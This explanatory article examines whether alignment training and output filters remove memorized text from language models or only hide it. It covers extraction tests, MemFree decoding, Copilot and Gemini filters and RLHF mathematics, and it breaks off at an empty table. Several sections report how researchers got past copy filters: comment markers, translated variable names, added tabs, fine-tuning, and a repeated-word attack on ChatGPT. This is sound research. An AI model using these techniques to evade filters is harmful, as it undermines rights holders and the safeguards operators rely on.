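# Whether alignment training and output filters hide memorized text or remove it

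## What memorized text is, and what hiding or removing it would mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can reproduce long passages of their training text, yet a chatbot will often refuse when a user asks it to recite a book. The book may be absent from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or a safeguard may be blocking the output.

The difference between hiding and removing memorized text matters in copyright lawsuits. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extracting books from production language models* that many of the open legal questions depend on whether training has encoded a given work in the weights and, separately, on whether anyone can extract it.

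### From training text to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program then uses a decoding rule to pick one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Under the simplest rule, greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same output. Chatbots usually draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

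The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which get most of their values in pretraining. Developers run a huge amount of text through the model, much of it from the web. At each position, they compare the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a help page that also says models keep no copies of their training data, gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". It could end with "right", "around" or "back", and pretraining on many such sentences spreads the probability over all of them.

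When a passage recurs across the web, each repetition pushes the weights toward the same continuation. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that the share of passages a model could complete word for word rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies in its training data. Pretraining treats a rule of grammar and a verbatim paragraph the same way. Both improve the predictions, and the model stores both in the same weights, with no separate entry for the paragraph that an engineer could look up and delete.

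Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Most products use an aligned model, which is a base model trained further to follow instructions, converse and refuse some requests. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) observes that reciting training text is close to what pretraining asks for, whereas alignment rewards answers that human raters like, so recitation may no longer score well. Chat software also wraps each message in a template, so that the model begins a reply, whereas a base model would continue the user's sentence.

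Developers can place a safeguard at several points in this chain. Alignment training changes the model's weights. Unlearning also changes them, so that the model behaves as if it had never seen chosen data. A decoding constraint rules out certain tokens during generation without changing the weights. An output filter acts last and is software outside the weights that blocks or changes output matching known text. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, adds that developers can intervene on the prompt or the model's internal activations.

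Constraints and filters cannot remove memorized text, because they leave the model's weights unchanged. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", class them as inference-time interventions. Safeguards that change the weights are harder to judge, because they may erase a passage or only make a refusal more probable than the passage.

### Why fifty tokens

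Memorized text is training text that a model can reproduce word for word or nearly so. By convention, researchers count only passages of at least 50 tokens. The number of words in 50 tokens depends on the material. Carlini and colleagues put it at about 25 in the training data of the GPT-Neo models, which includes source code, while Nasr and colleagues give about 38.

The threshold is meant to exclude coincidental matches, since any fluent writer, human or machine, will sometimes repeat a short phrase that already exists. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested how long such matches get. They took news articles written after the largest training datasets were assembled and measured their overlap with older text. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that figure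 to be safe and also discarded matches with little information, such as lists of numbers or repeated spaces.

A more recent experiment, in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the length of the continuation matters. It used OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public. The model was given 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data had been collected, and was tested on whether it continued them exactly. When the continuation was only 10 tokens long, the model got 7.54% of the training passages right and 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have memorized. Roughly a quarter of the apparent copying was therefore good guessing. At 50 tokens the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been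 in the training data.

The exact-match convention misses near-verbatim copies, which a reader would call copies even though some words, spellings or spaces differ. It also excludes knowledge that has no fixed wording, so giving Paris as the capital of France does not by itself count as reproducing memorized text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists many alternative definitions, some of which allow small edits, while others count how many attempts it takes before a passage appears.

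### Extraction with and without the passage in hand

Getting a model to output memorized text is called extraction. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) distinguishes memorization, which concerns what the weights encode, from extraction, which concerns what appears in the output. A model may therefore have memorized a passage that nobody has yet extracted.

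Most published figures come from discoverable extraction, a test in which someone who already has the passage gives the model the start of it, typically 50 tokens, and checks whether the model produces the next 50. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a training document that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". The number counts as extractable if it is the model's most probable continuation of "My phone number is". According to Ahmed and colleagues, discoverable extraction is the most common procedure both in research and in the reports that companies publish with new models.

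How much memorized text a test finds depends on how much of each passage the tester supplies. On a test set that deliberately over-represented repeated text, Carlini and colleagues got the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model to complete 33% of sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450 tokens. The weights were the same in both runs, but a tester who used only the shorter prompt would have found about half as much memorized text.

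An outsider testing what a model will reveal usually has no training passages to start from. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used a cruder method for this situation. They prompted the model with hundreds of millions of random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and searched the output for runs of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data. For GPT-Neo 6B, they could compare the extracted text with a set of sequences that Carlini and colleagues had already tested for discoverable memorization.

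| GPT-Neo 6B, number of sequences | Completed from its true opening | Not completed from its true opening |
|---|---|---|
| Found by random prompting | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not found by random prompting | 3,211 | 11,019 |

Random prompting recovered a little over a third of the sequences that the discoverable test had found, even after the model had generated several hundred billion tokens. That is a great deal for a method that uses no knowledge of the training data, but it also means that most of the known memorized text never surfaced. (The proportions hold for this set of sequences only. Across whole training sets, many models complete about 1% of the text from a 50-token opening.)

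The model output another 618 sequences under random prompting but failed to complete them when the discoverable test gave it their real openings. Nasr and colleagues suspect this is because the test used greedy decoding, which allowed one deterministic attempt per passage, while random prompting allowed an enormous number of varied attempts. The discoverable test is therefore not an upper bound on what a model has memorized, though it is often treated as one. Some of the 11,019 sequences that neither method found could also be memorized.

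### Checking a copy when the training data are secret

GPT-Neo's training data are public, so a computer can look up each suspected copy, but the companies behind commercial chatbots do not publish theirs. Earlier researchers had the same problem with GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, so they searched Google for the model's output. They confirmed about 600 memorized examples, and for some time the low number made extraction look like a minor problem. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the number was low mostly because checking was slow, and that models had been emitting far more training text than anyone had time to verify.

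They replaced the manual search with an automated search of a 9-terabyte corpus, made by merging four large public training datasets drawn mainly from the web. They indexed the corpus with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the text that begins there. This lets a program find any 50-token run by repeatedly halving the list. A match shows only that the passage exists in the corpus. The inference that the model was trained on a copy of it depends on how unlikely the model would be to produce such a long, specific string by accident.

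That inference fails if the prompt already contains the passage. Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat texts supplied in the prompt, and it repeated training text and unfamiliar text equally well.

An output with no match in the corpus may still be memorized, because the model may have been trained on a page that the corpus lacks. The method therefore gives a lower bound on memorization. Nasr and colleagues tested this by taking 494 outputs from ChatGPT and searching the web for each by hand. They found 150 of them online, but the automatic search of the corpus had caught only 70. The automatic search missed about half of what the manual search found, though part of the gap arose because the manual search also accepted nearly verbatim matches.

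### Suppression and removal

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) complain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that discussions of unlearning confuse two goals that need different methods. Suppression makes a model output a text less often, but its weights can still produce it. After removal, the model can produce the text no more readily than a model never trained on it.

The second definition needs the comparison because some text is easy to guess, so requiring that a model never output the text would be the wrong standard. Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-Neo's training passages to a GPT-2 model of similar size that had been trained on a different dataset. The GPT-2 model completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases, while the GPT-Neo model completed 40%. Any competent model would complete roughly 6%, and a removal method should not push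 a model below that rate.

GPT-2 was only a stand-in for a proper reference model, which is trained the same way but without the text in question. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) trains many models on random subsets of the data and measures memorization of a document as the average performance on it among models that trained on it minus the average among models that did not. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trains matched pairs of models at a larger scale, with up to 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair learned from an ordinary English corpus, and the other from the same corpus with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted up to 256 times each.

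Wei and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a model can lose text it once learned. When they inserted the passages only during the first quarter of pretraining, the finished model showed no memorization of them, although they treat their tests as a lower bound on what a model retains.

"Without the text" also needs a careful definition, because deleting exact copies of a text can leave altered or partial copies in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues pretrained models, collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete, deleted every exact occurrence from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences. Some of these had survived in the data as near-duplicates or fragments, and others were predictable. A stricter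 filter that also deleted partial matches reduced the figure to about 1%. A reference model whose training data still contain a lightly edited copy of a book is poor evidence of what a model trained without the book would do.

An invented passage may make the states easier to picture. Suppose that a story containing these two sentences appeared many times in a model's training data:

> The ferry to Orrin Sound left at ten past six with eleven goats and a crated harmonium aboard. Nobody on the quay remarked that the captain was missing, because the captain had been missing, on and off, since Lent, and the mate, who steered by the smell of the kelp sheds, had so far put only two passengers ashore in the wrong county.

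When a base model that has memorized the story is given the first sentence, it writes the second, a little over 50 tokens, word for word. If an output filter is added, the model still generates the sentence, but the filter blocks it before the user sees it. After alignment training, the model may instead say that it cannot reproduce the story and offer a summary. This training changes the weights, but a different prompt or some fine-tuning (further training of the finished model on a small dataset) may still get the model to write the sentence. If so, alignment training only hid the sentence, as the filter did.

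A model from which the passage is gone would continue the first sentence in its own way, perhaps with the goats getting loose. Longer openings, repeated attempts and fine-tuning on other stories would make it no more likely than the reference model to produce the missing captain. Yoon and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the whole model to be approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the data, so it would also have to lose any skill it learned from the story. They also warn against treating a blanket refusal as success, since it can reduce a textual overlap score to zero while the model behaves quite unlike the retrained one. An aligned model may also refuse to recite a book that was never in its training data.

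## How output filters work and what gets past them

An output filter does not change the model's weights, so its value depends on how well it recognizes copied text. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocks almost every exact copy to see what would still get through. GitHub had already added a filter to Copilot, its code-writing assistant, but had published neither the algorithm nor the training data, so outsiders could study that filter only by observing its behavior.

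### Blocking a copy one token at a time

The simplest filter waits until the model has finished, compares the whole output with the training data and, if they match, discards the output and runs the model again. Ippolito and colleagues call this retroactive censoring and point out two weaknesses. If the model assigns very high probability to a memorized passage, it will generate that passage on every run, so the user gets nothing. And if the output starts as a copy but then diverges, the whole output no longer matches, so the filter lets the copied part through.

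Their own design, MemFree decoding, checks the text while the model is writing it. (Strictly, this makes it a decoding constraint, but it uses the same test for copying as a filter that acts at the end.) It works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, and the experiments set n to 10. The developer first goes through the training data and stores its 10-grams. Generation then runs as follows:

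1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. The program joins the chosen token to the nine before it and looks up the resulting 10-gram.
3. If the 10-gram is in the store, the program sets that token's probability to zero and chooses again from the rest.
4. If not, the program accepts the token and moves on to the next position.

The program needs only one lookup per candidate token, because it has already checked every 10-gram that ended earlier. The method works with any decoding rule. Under greedy decoding, the program tries the most probable token first and moves to the next most probable after each rejection. In one passage from a novel, it rejected "said" and "replied" before it accepted "answered".

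The lookups have to be fast, and the training data, a public dataset called the Pile, took up about 800 GB, so Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter. This compact structure can test whether an item belongs to a set without storing the item itself. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a 10-gram, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a 10-gram, the program computes its positions in the same way and checks the bits. If any bit is 0, the program never stored that 10-gram. If all the bits are 1, it probably did, but other 10-grams may together have set those bits.

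A Bloom filter never misses a stored 10-gram, because the program never turns a bit back to 0. It does sometimes block new text, at a rate that the designer can choose by spending more or less memory. For N stored items and a false-positive rate f, the row needs

m = −N ln f / (ln 2)² bits

and k = (m/N) ln 2 hash functions, both rounded up. At a rate of 1%, which Ippolito and colleagues used, this comes to about 9.6 bits per 10-gram and seven hash functions. Storing every 10-gram in the Pile, including those that occur only once, would have taken 40.5 GB. Repeated text is the most likely to be memorized, so they left out the rarer 10-grams and got the filter down to 1.6 GB, which is room for more than a billion of them. A single processor core could run 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds.

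The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each lookup, and a long text needs many lookups. A new passage of 200 tokens has about an 87% chance of setting off at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A false alarm usually does little harm, since the program only swaps one token for the next best. Correct matches can do more harm, because some 10-grams recur for good reason. The store includes one from the name of the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which a summary of a bill may well need to mention. In a set of bill summaries, 89% of the reference answers contained at least one 10-gram that the filter would have blocked, counting both false alarms and real matches. The filter worked less well in languages other than English, because GPT-Neo's vocabulary splits their words into many small tokens, so ten tokens may cover only a few words. In one Russian dataset, 43% of all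 10-grams set off the filter.

### Five changes in fifty tokens

MemFree forbids ten matching tokens in a row and permits everything else. The invented story about the ferry to Orrin Sound shows how little this demands. Suppose that the filter has stored all of the story's 10-grams, and count each word and punctuation mark as one token. A user gives the model the first sentence. The model is about to continue with "Nobody", but this would complete a stored 10-gram, so the program blocks it and the model writes "Few". The model can now copy nine tokens freely, since every 10-gram that ends in one of them also contains the new word "Few". The tenth would complete a stored 10-gram again, and the program forces another change. Over the first 50 tokens, the model has to depart from the original at positions 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41:

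> **Few** on the quay remarked that the captain was missing**;** because the captain had been missing, on and **of**, since Lent, and the mate, who **navigated** by the smell of the kelp sheds, had **thus** far put only two passengers ashore in the wrong

The other 45 tokens are the original's, in the original order, and the output contains no stored 10-gram.

A real model may not return to the memorized passage after a forced change, because each forced word becomes part of the context for the next prediction. When GPT-Neo did return, its output often differed from the passage only slightly. In text about the California condor, the filter blocked "Wildlife" and the model produced "Wildife". Elsewhere it wrote "claims" for "claim" and "quarter" for "Quarter". The model produced the misspelling without being prompted to disguise anything, because it was the most probable continuation that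 the filter still allowed.

*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) tested MemFree with n set to 6, 12 and 24 tokens, and near-duplicates got through at every setting. Larger values interfered less with ordinary use but also blocked less copying. At 24, the model was almost as useful as without the filter, but the ferry passage would need only three changes to get through.

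### Measuring a near-verbatim copy

To count copies like these, testers have to measure how similar two texts are. One common measure is edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The altered ferry passage is five token edits from the original. Ippolito and colleagues counted character edits and divided by the length of the longer text, so that they could compare results for long and short passages. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* also uses Hamming distance, which compares two texts position by position. It is quicker to compute, but a single inserted word shifts everything after it, so a nearly perfect copy can look like a bad one.

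BLEU, a metric from machine translation research, measures how much wording two texts share. It calculates the share of the output's single tokens that also appear in the original, does the same for runs of two, three and four tokens, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. An identical text scores 1. In the ferry passage, 45 of the output's 50 single tokens also appear in the original, along with 40 of 49 pairs, 35 of 48 triples and 30 of 47 runs of four, which gives a BLEU of 0.76.

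Ippolito and colleagues counted an output as memorized if its BLEU score was above 0.75, so the ferry passage would just qualify. They then repeated Carlini and colleagues' earlier experiments without a filter, using this threshold instead of exact matching. In the worst case, this doubled the number of passages counted as memorized.

Later work also found a large undercount. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* adds up the probabilities of many near-copies, whereas the usual test checks a single output. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, it classed 2.57% of sequences as extractable, against 1.42% when only exact copies counted. A passage from *The Great Gatsby* shows why the counts differ. Given the passage's opening, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of continuing it exactly. Two other continuations, both nearly identical to the book,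 were about 15% and 7% likely, so the chance of getting some close copy was at least 36%.

Ippolito and colleagues warn that the 0.75 threshold can also overcount, because a human judge might not regard every output above it as a copy. In an appendix, they report more confidently that every example they read above the threshold was unambiguous memorization. But reading examples can't establish that an output was memorized, since a model may produce something very similar to a training text even if it was never trained on that text.

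*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) compares OLMo-3-32B with an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Given the openings of Python functions from a dataset used late in its training, the finished model completed 1.6% of them with a BLEU score of at least 0.75. The checkpoint, saved before training on that dataset, completed 1.2%. Some of this 1.2% may also be memorization, because the earlier training data could have contained nearly identical code, and the rest is probably routine code that any good model would write. Either way, a tester with only the finished model would have attributed the full 1.6% to the later dataset.

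The same experiments also revealed copying that BLEU misses. Meeus and colleagues ran the original functions and the model's versions on the same inputs and compared the results. The model restructured one function so thoroughly that its BLEU was only 0.26, but its results still matched the original's on 80% of the inputs. The earlier checkpoint's version matched on none. Text similarity missed over 90% of the functions that this test flagged. The usual definition of memorized text doesn't cover reproducing what a program does, but a company may still be harmed if its pricing rules leak this way.

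### What MemFree achieved

The filter stopped almost all exact copying. Ippolito and colleagues tested it on GPT-Neo models by discoverable extraction, using passages that Carlini and colleagues had selected from the Pile. Without the filter, the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced more than 12,000 passages word for word. With the filter, it reproduced four, which got through because they occurred fewer than ten times in the training data and the experimenters had not stored them.

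The filter also sharply reduced near-verbatim copying. Larger models produced text closer to the original without the filter, but with it, average BLEU stayed around 0.6 for every size from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The reduction was greatest for the passages repeated most often in the training data, where copying is worst. Outputs that had not resembled the original without the filter hardly changed.

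An average of 0.6 still means a lot of shared wording, and some individual outputs remained close copies. Many of these were lists of numbers, where changing one digit or adding a stray letter is enough to get past the filter, after which the sequence continues. In 0.16% of cases, the filter increased the output's similarity to the original by more than 0.1, apparently because blocking the model's first choice pushed it back toward the memorized text.

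### Prompts that change the style of a copy

MemFree forces small changes in the model's output, but a user can also ask for a different style from the start, as Ippolito and colleagues showed with Copilot. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes the optional filter that Copilot had gained that June, which blocked suggestions of 150 or more characters if they matched public code apart from whitespace.

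Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot's filter with a famous function from the video game Quake, which quickly approximates one divided by the square root of a number. When they typed the start of the function, Copilot stopped before completing it. When they put a "#", which marks a comment in Python, at the start of each line, Copilot wrote out the whole algorithm as comments. It also completed the function when they translated the variable names into French ("number" became "nombre") or Spanish, or put an underscore in front of each one. The model continued the passage in the new style, and the filter no longer found a match.

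Copilot's output sometimes got past its filter without any such trick. Given text common in the Pile, Copilot reproduced a standard software license with misspellings and changed capitals. In another case, the output differed from the original only in whitespace, which the filter was supposed to ignore. Ippolito and colleagues suspected that the filter did not treat tabs and spaces as equivalent, and found that adding tabs to the Quake function also got it past the filter.

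They ran a similar test on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and PaLM, a Google model from 2022. Neither had a filter, so the test showed what output an exact-match filter would have had to check. The models received the first 100 words of well-known texts unchanged, with double spaces, in lowercase or in capitals. The table shows how many texts two versions of GPT-3 continued with a BLEU score of at least 0.75.

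| Style of the prompt | 42 software licenses, original GPT-3 | 42 software licenses, GPT-3 v2 | 100 famous speeches, original GPT-3 | 100 famous speeches, GPT-3 v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 23 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Double spaces | 8 | 25 | 1 | 6 |
| Lowercase | 14 | 25 | 14 | 11 |
| Capitals | 1 | 13 | 0 | 3 |

Changing the style made copying rarer, and capitals nearly stopped it in the original GPT-3, probably because few speeches appear on the web in capitals. Copying fell much less in the second version and in the larger of two PaLM models. A developer can catch these particular styles by converting everything to lowercase and single spaces before the comparison. Renamed variables and translated comments are harder to undo, and Ippolito and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the styles in advance, especially as models get better at following them.

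### Filters in current products

The Copilot tests date from 2022, and Ippolito and colleagues sent their paper to GitHub and OpenAI before publishing it. Copilot's users can still choose to block matching code. According to GitHub, most Copilot products then check each suggestion and the code around it for matches, in stretches of about 150 characters, and hide the suggestion if they find "a match, or a near match". In its 2022 documentation, GitHub also promised to catch near matches, so the current description is little evidence that the filter has become stricter.

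GitHub compares Copilot's suggestions with an index of all public repositories on GitHub, and it refreshes the index every few months. The index leaves out private repositories and anything hosted elsewhere, so Copilot could copy code from another website without setting off the filter. Matches typically occur in fewer than 1% of suggestions.

Users can also let matching code through and see where it came from. GitHub (2023) introduced this option in a test version that listed the repositories containing the code and their licenses. Copilot's coding agent, which works through whole programming tasks in the background, offers only this option. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent ignores the block setting and highlights matching code in its session logs with a link to the original. So a developer who has chosen to block copies may still get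 them from the agent, and has to read the logs to find out.

In 2022, Copilot reproduced the Quake algorithm in full after a different comment style got the code past the output filter, which had been blocking text that the model could already produce. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, nevertheless says that Copilot's models "may be trained on public code, but do not contain any code".

Microsoft also sells filtering as a service to companies that build on language models. It covers four kinds of text, and Microsoft sets a limit for each:

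- For news articles, the service flags more than 200 characters that are identical or "substantially similar" to the original.
- For selected web content, which currently means the health site WebMD, the limit is also 200 characters.
- For song lyrics, it is 11 words.
- For recipes, the service ignores ingredient lists and basic instructions but flags 40 characters or more of a matching anecdote or creative description.

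Novels are not among the four categories, although one suggested use mentions excerpts from books. The index for the separate code filter stops at April 6, 2023, so the filter cannot detect code first published on GitHub after that date. The "substantially similar" rule is broader than an exact match and might catch the altered ferry passage if the story had appeared in a newspaper, but Microsoft does not explain how the service measures similarity.

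### Gemini's recitation stops

Google's Gemini models have a filter that sometimes identifies the work it has detected. When Gemini stops writing, the software returns a code for the reason. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* defines the code RECITATION as a stop because the content "potentially contains copyright violations". Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says only that the output "may resemble certain data". It advises developers to make their prompts as distinctive as possible and to raise the temperature, a setting that gives less probable tokens a better chance. Both steps make the model less likely to reproduce a passage word for word, and may turn an exact copy into a near-verbatim one.

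In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning could get Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce books. For *The Hunger Games*, *Sapiens*, *A Game of Thrones* and others, the response was often empty and came with a RECITATION code, the book's title, and start and end indices. The researchers conclude that Google keeps copies of these books both in the model's weights and in the system that checks the output.

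A stop that names *Sapiens* shows that Google's checking system can connect a piece of output with that book. The system could do this without a readable copy by using a table of fingerprints with a title attached to each, much as a Bloom filter can recognize a 10-gram without storing its words. The indices do not prove that Google keeps a readable copy, because Google Cloud describes them as positions in "the content", which in this record means the model's response, not the book.

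A RECITATION code is stronger evidence of a copy in the weights in this experiment than it would normally be, because the prompts were plot summaries. These sometimes shared a phrase with the book but did not contain its passages, so if the model wrote a long match, it must have drawn the wording from its weights. But the filter emptied the response, so the researchers could not see how long the match was or how closely it followed the book.

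In ordinary use, the text that sets off the filter may come from the prompt. *finishReason*, a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, reports frequent stops in a legal assistant that analyzes contracts and court reports uploaded by its users. One prompt was about 255,000 tokens long, most of it the document itself. In *New RECITATION false positives in public domain works*, another user describes having Gemini transcribe scans of books that were hundreds of years old. Its refusals had risen from 1 in 2,000 pages to 1 in 50, and telling the model that the book was in the public domain made no difference. A model that had never seen these books in training could have set off the same filter by transcribing them correctly.

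## What alignment training changes in a model that has memorized text

The model behind an ordinary chatbot seldom produces much memorized text for an output filter to catch. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) notes that chat models tend not to emit training data under standard extraction tests. Three effects reduce how much text these tests extract. The chat format keeps the model from just continuing a user's text, instruction tuning changes its default response, and preference training rewards it for refusing some requests. None of these effects requires deleting a passage from the weights.

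### The chat format

Chat software wraps a message in a template that ends with a marker for the assistant's reply. When a user sends the first sentence of the ferry story, the chat model predicts what follows the marker, but in the training data the second sentence came directly after the first.

Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, measured the effect of the chat template alone. They tested three instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, OLMo and Falcon families, on about 50,000 passages of web text. For each passage, they computed the probability that the model would continue the opening with the next 32 tokens exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was above roughly 1 in 9 million, a generous threshold that assumes an attacker can make millions of attempts. Given 128 tokens of plain text, the Llama model had 659 extractable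 passages. Adding the chat template substantially lowered measured memorization in all three models, at every opening length.

The weights were the same with and without the template, so forgetting cannot explain the drop. Adding text is not enough to cause it either. When the researchers put an unrelated document in front of the 128-token openings, the Llama model had 665 extractable passages, nearly all of them the same ones as before. The template matters because it comes between the opening and its continuation. Anyone who has a model's weights can leave the template out, but a customer of a commercial chatbot usually cannot, because the provider's software adds it.

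### Instruction tuning and refusals

A base model is not trained to stop when it has answered a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida, and then produced text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Instruction tuning trains the model further on example requests and good responses, which teaches it to use the format of a conversation and follow instructions.

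Alignment training makes a model answer prompts rather than continue them, which hinders extraction even when the model isn't refusing anything. Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write out a meaningless fragment of web markup and then continue. It copied the fragment and asked how it could help. They also gave it the start of a passage about the BBC that they later showed it had memorized, stopping at the words "The total number of staff is". ChatGPT treated the unfinished sentence as a badly written question and replied that the user had not provided complete information about the number of staff.

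Preference training can make a model refuse some requests outright. People rate or compare responses, and developers use these ratings and comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores each response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters prefer a polite refusal to a recited chapter, the model becomes more likely to refuse.

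Refusals may account for only a small part of the difference between chatbots and base models. In *Alpaca against Vicuna*, Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024) gave two OpenAI models the openings of 300 passages from the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 refused about 14% of the requests and GPT-4o about 26%. The models answered the rest, though an answer can be a paraphrase or an invented continuation. When the researchers replaced the openings with specially written instructions, neither model refused any requests.

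### What reinforcement learning optimizes

In its usual form, RLHF looks for the model π that maximizes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − α KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)) ]

Here x is a training prompt, y is a response that the model generates for it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that response. E is the average over prompts and responses. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π(·|x) is its probability distribution over all possible responses. π₀ is the starting model, normally an instruction-tuned model.

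KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old:

KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)) = Σ π(y|x) ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The sum runs over all responses y and is zero if the two models agree completely. The coefficient α, often written β, sets how strongly training penalizes differences between them. Developers include this penalty because the reward model makes mistakes, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model trained on reward alone may exploit them. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) saw an extreme case in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. Their reward model probably associated comments in Python code with high scores, and with α at only 0.005, the language model eventually answered every prompt with "#", the symbol that starts a comment.

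The objective has an exact solution for each prompt:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model therefore multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the starting model toward high-reward responses.

Suppose a user asks for the rest of the ferry story, and the starting model has a 60% chance of reciting it and a 1% chance of refusing. The reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. With α at 0.5, the best model still recites the story 56% of the time. With α at 0.1, the figure falls to 0.27%, and at 0.005 it is too small to observe. The probability never reaches zero, because the solution multiplies a positive probability by a positive factor.

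This puts little pressure on the model to erase the story. The objective averages over responses to the training prompts, so it contains no term for a plain-text opening that never appears among them. If a prompt does appear but the reward model scores every response equally, the factors cancel and the best model for that prompt is the starting model, memorized passages included. Training also uses responses that the model generates, so once the model rarely recites the text for a given prompt, the reward model rarely scores a recitation and training does little to reduce it further.

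The penalty gives old text only weak protection. Because the sum weights each response by its new probability, dropping a response adds little to the penalty. Deleting the 60% recitation and sharing its probability among the other responses, in proportion to their existing probabilities, lowers the reward by α × 0.92, or about 0.09 units when α is 0.1. The penalty is a strong barrier to new text, because it becomes infinite if the model gives any probability to a response that the starting model could never produce. The case against erasure therefore depends more on which prompts and responses the training covers than on the penalty.

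This is also only an expectation, because the solution treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Training the model to refuse in a chat could therefore damage its ability to continue the story from plain text. Some recent training also doesn't match the formula. *DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty when training models to reason at length, because their outputs need to move far from the starting model's. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces π₀ with a recent copy of the model in training, so the penalty no longer measures distance from the original model.

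Experiments on whether a small KL divergence means little forgetting have given mixed results. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the divergence reliably predicts how much a model forgets, and that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found only a moderate correlation of 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but calculated each correlation from only six data points. All three papers measured the loss of skills, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. A model could lose either these skills or a memorized paragraph without losing the other.

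### The comparison between two GPT-3.5 models

The best-known measurement of the difference comes from Nasr and colleagues, who compared two OpenAI models. gpt-3.5-turbo was the chat model behind ChatGPT. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct followed instructions but did not use a conversational format, so it would continue a text more readily. The researchers ran their random-prompting test on both and checked the output against their 9-terabyte corpus. Copied 50-token sequences made up 0.02% of the chat model's tokens and at least 0.85% of the instruct model's, about 40 times as much. (In a smaller run with 1,000 prompts per model, the figures were 0.08% and 2.48%.)

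The chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, might have memorized less than the instruct model because it was smaller or learned from different data. OpenAI had not published the size or training data of either model. Nasr and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo was unlikely to be very small because it performed so well. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't rule out a difference in training data.

A second experiment is more informative. The researchers had made the chat model output thousands of memorized strings by getting it to repeat one word over and over, so they knew it could produce them. They took the 1,000 longest strings, removed the last 50 tokens of each and asked both models to complete them.

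| Result on 1,000 strings that the chat model had output | gpt-3.5-turbo | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
|---|---|---|
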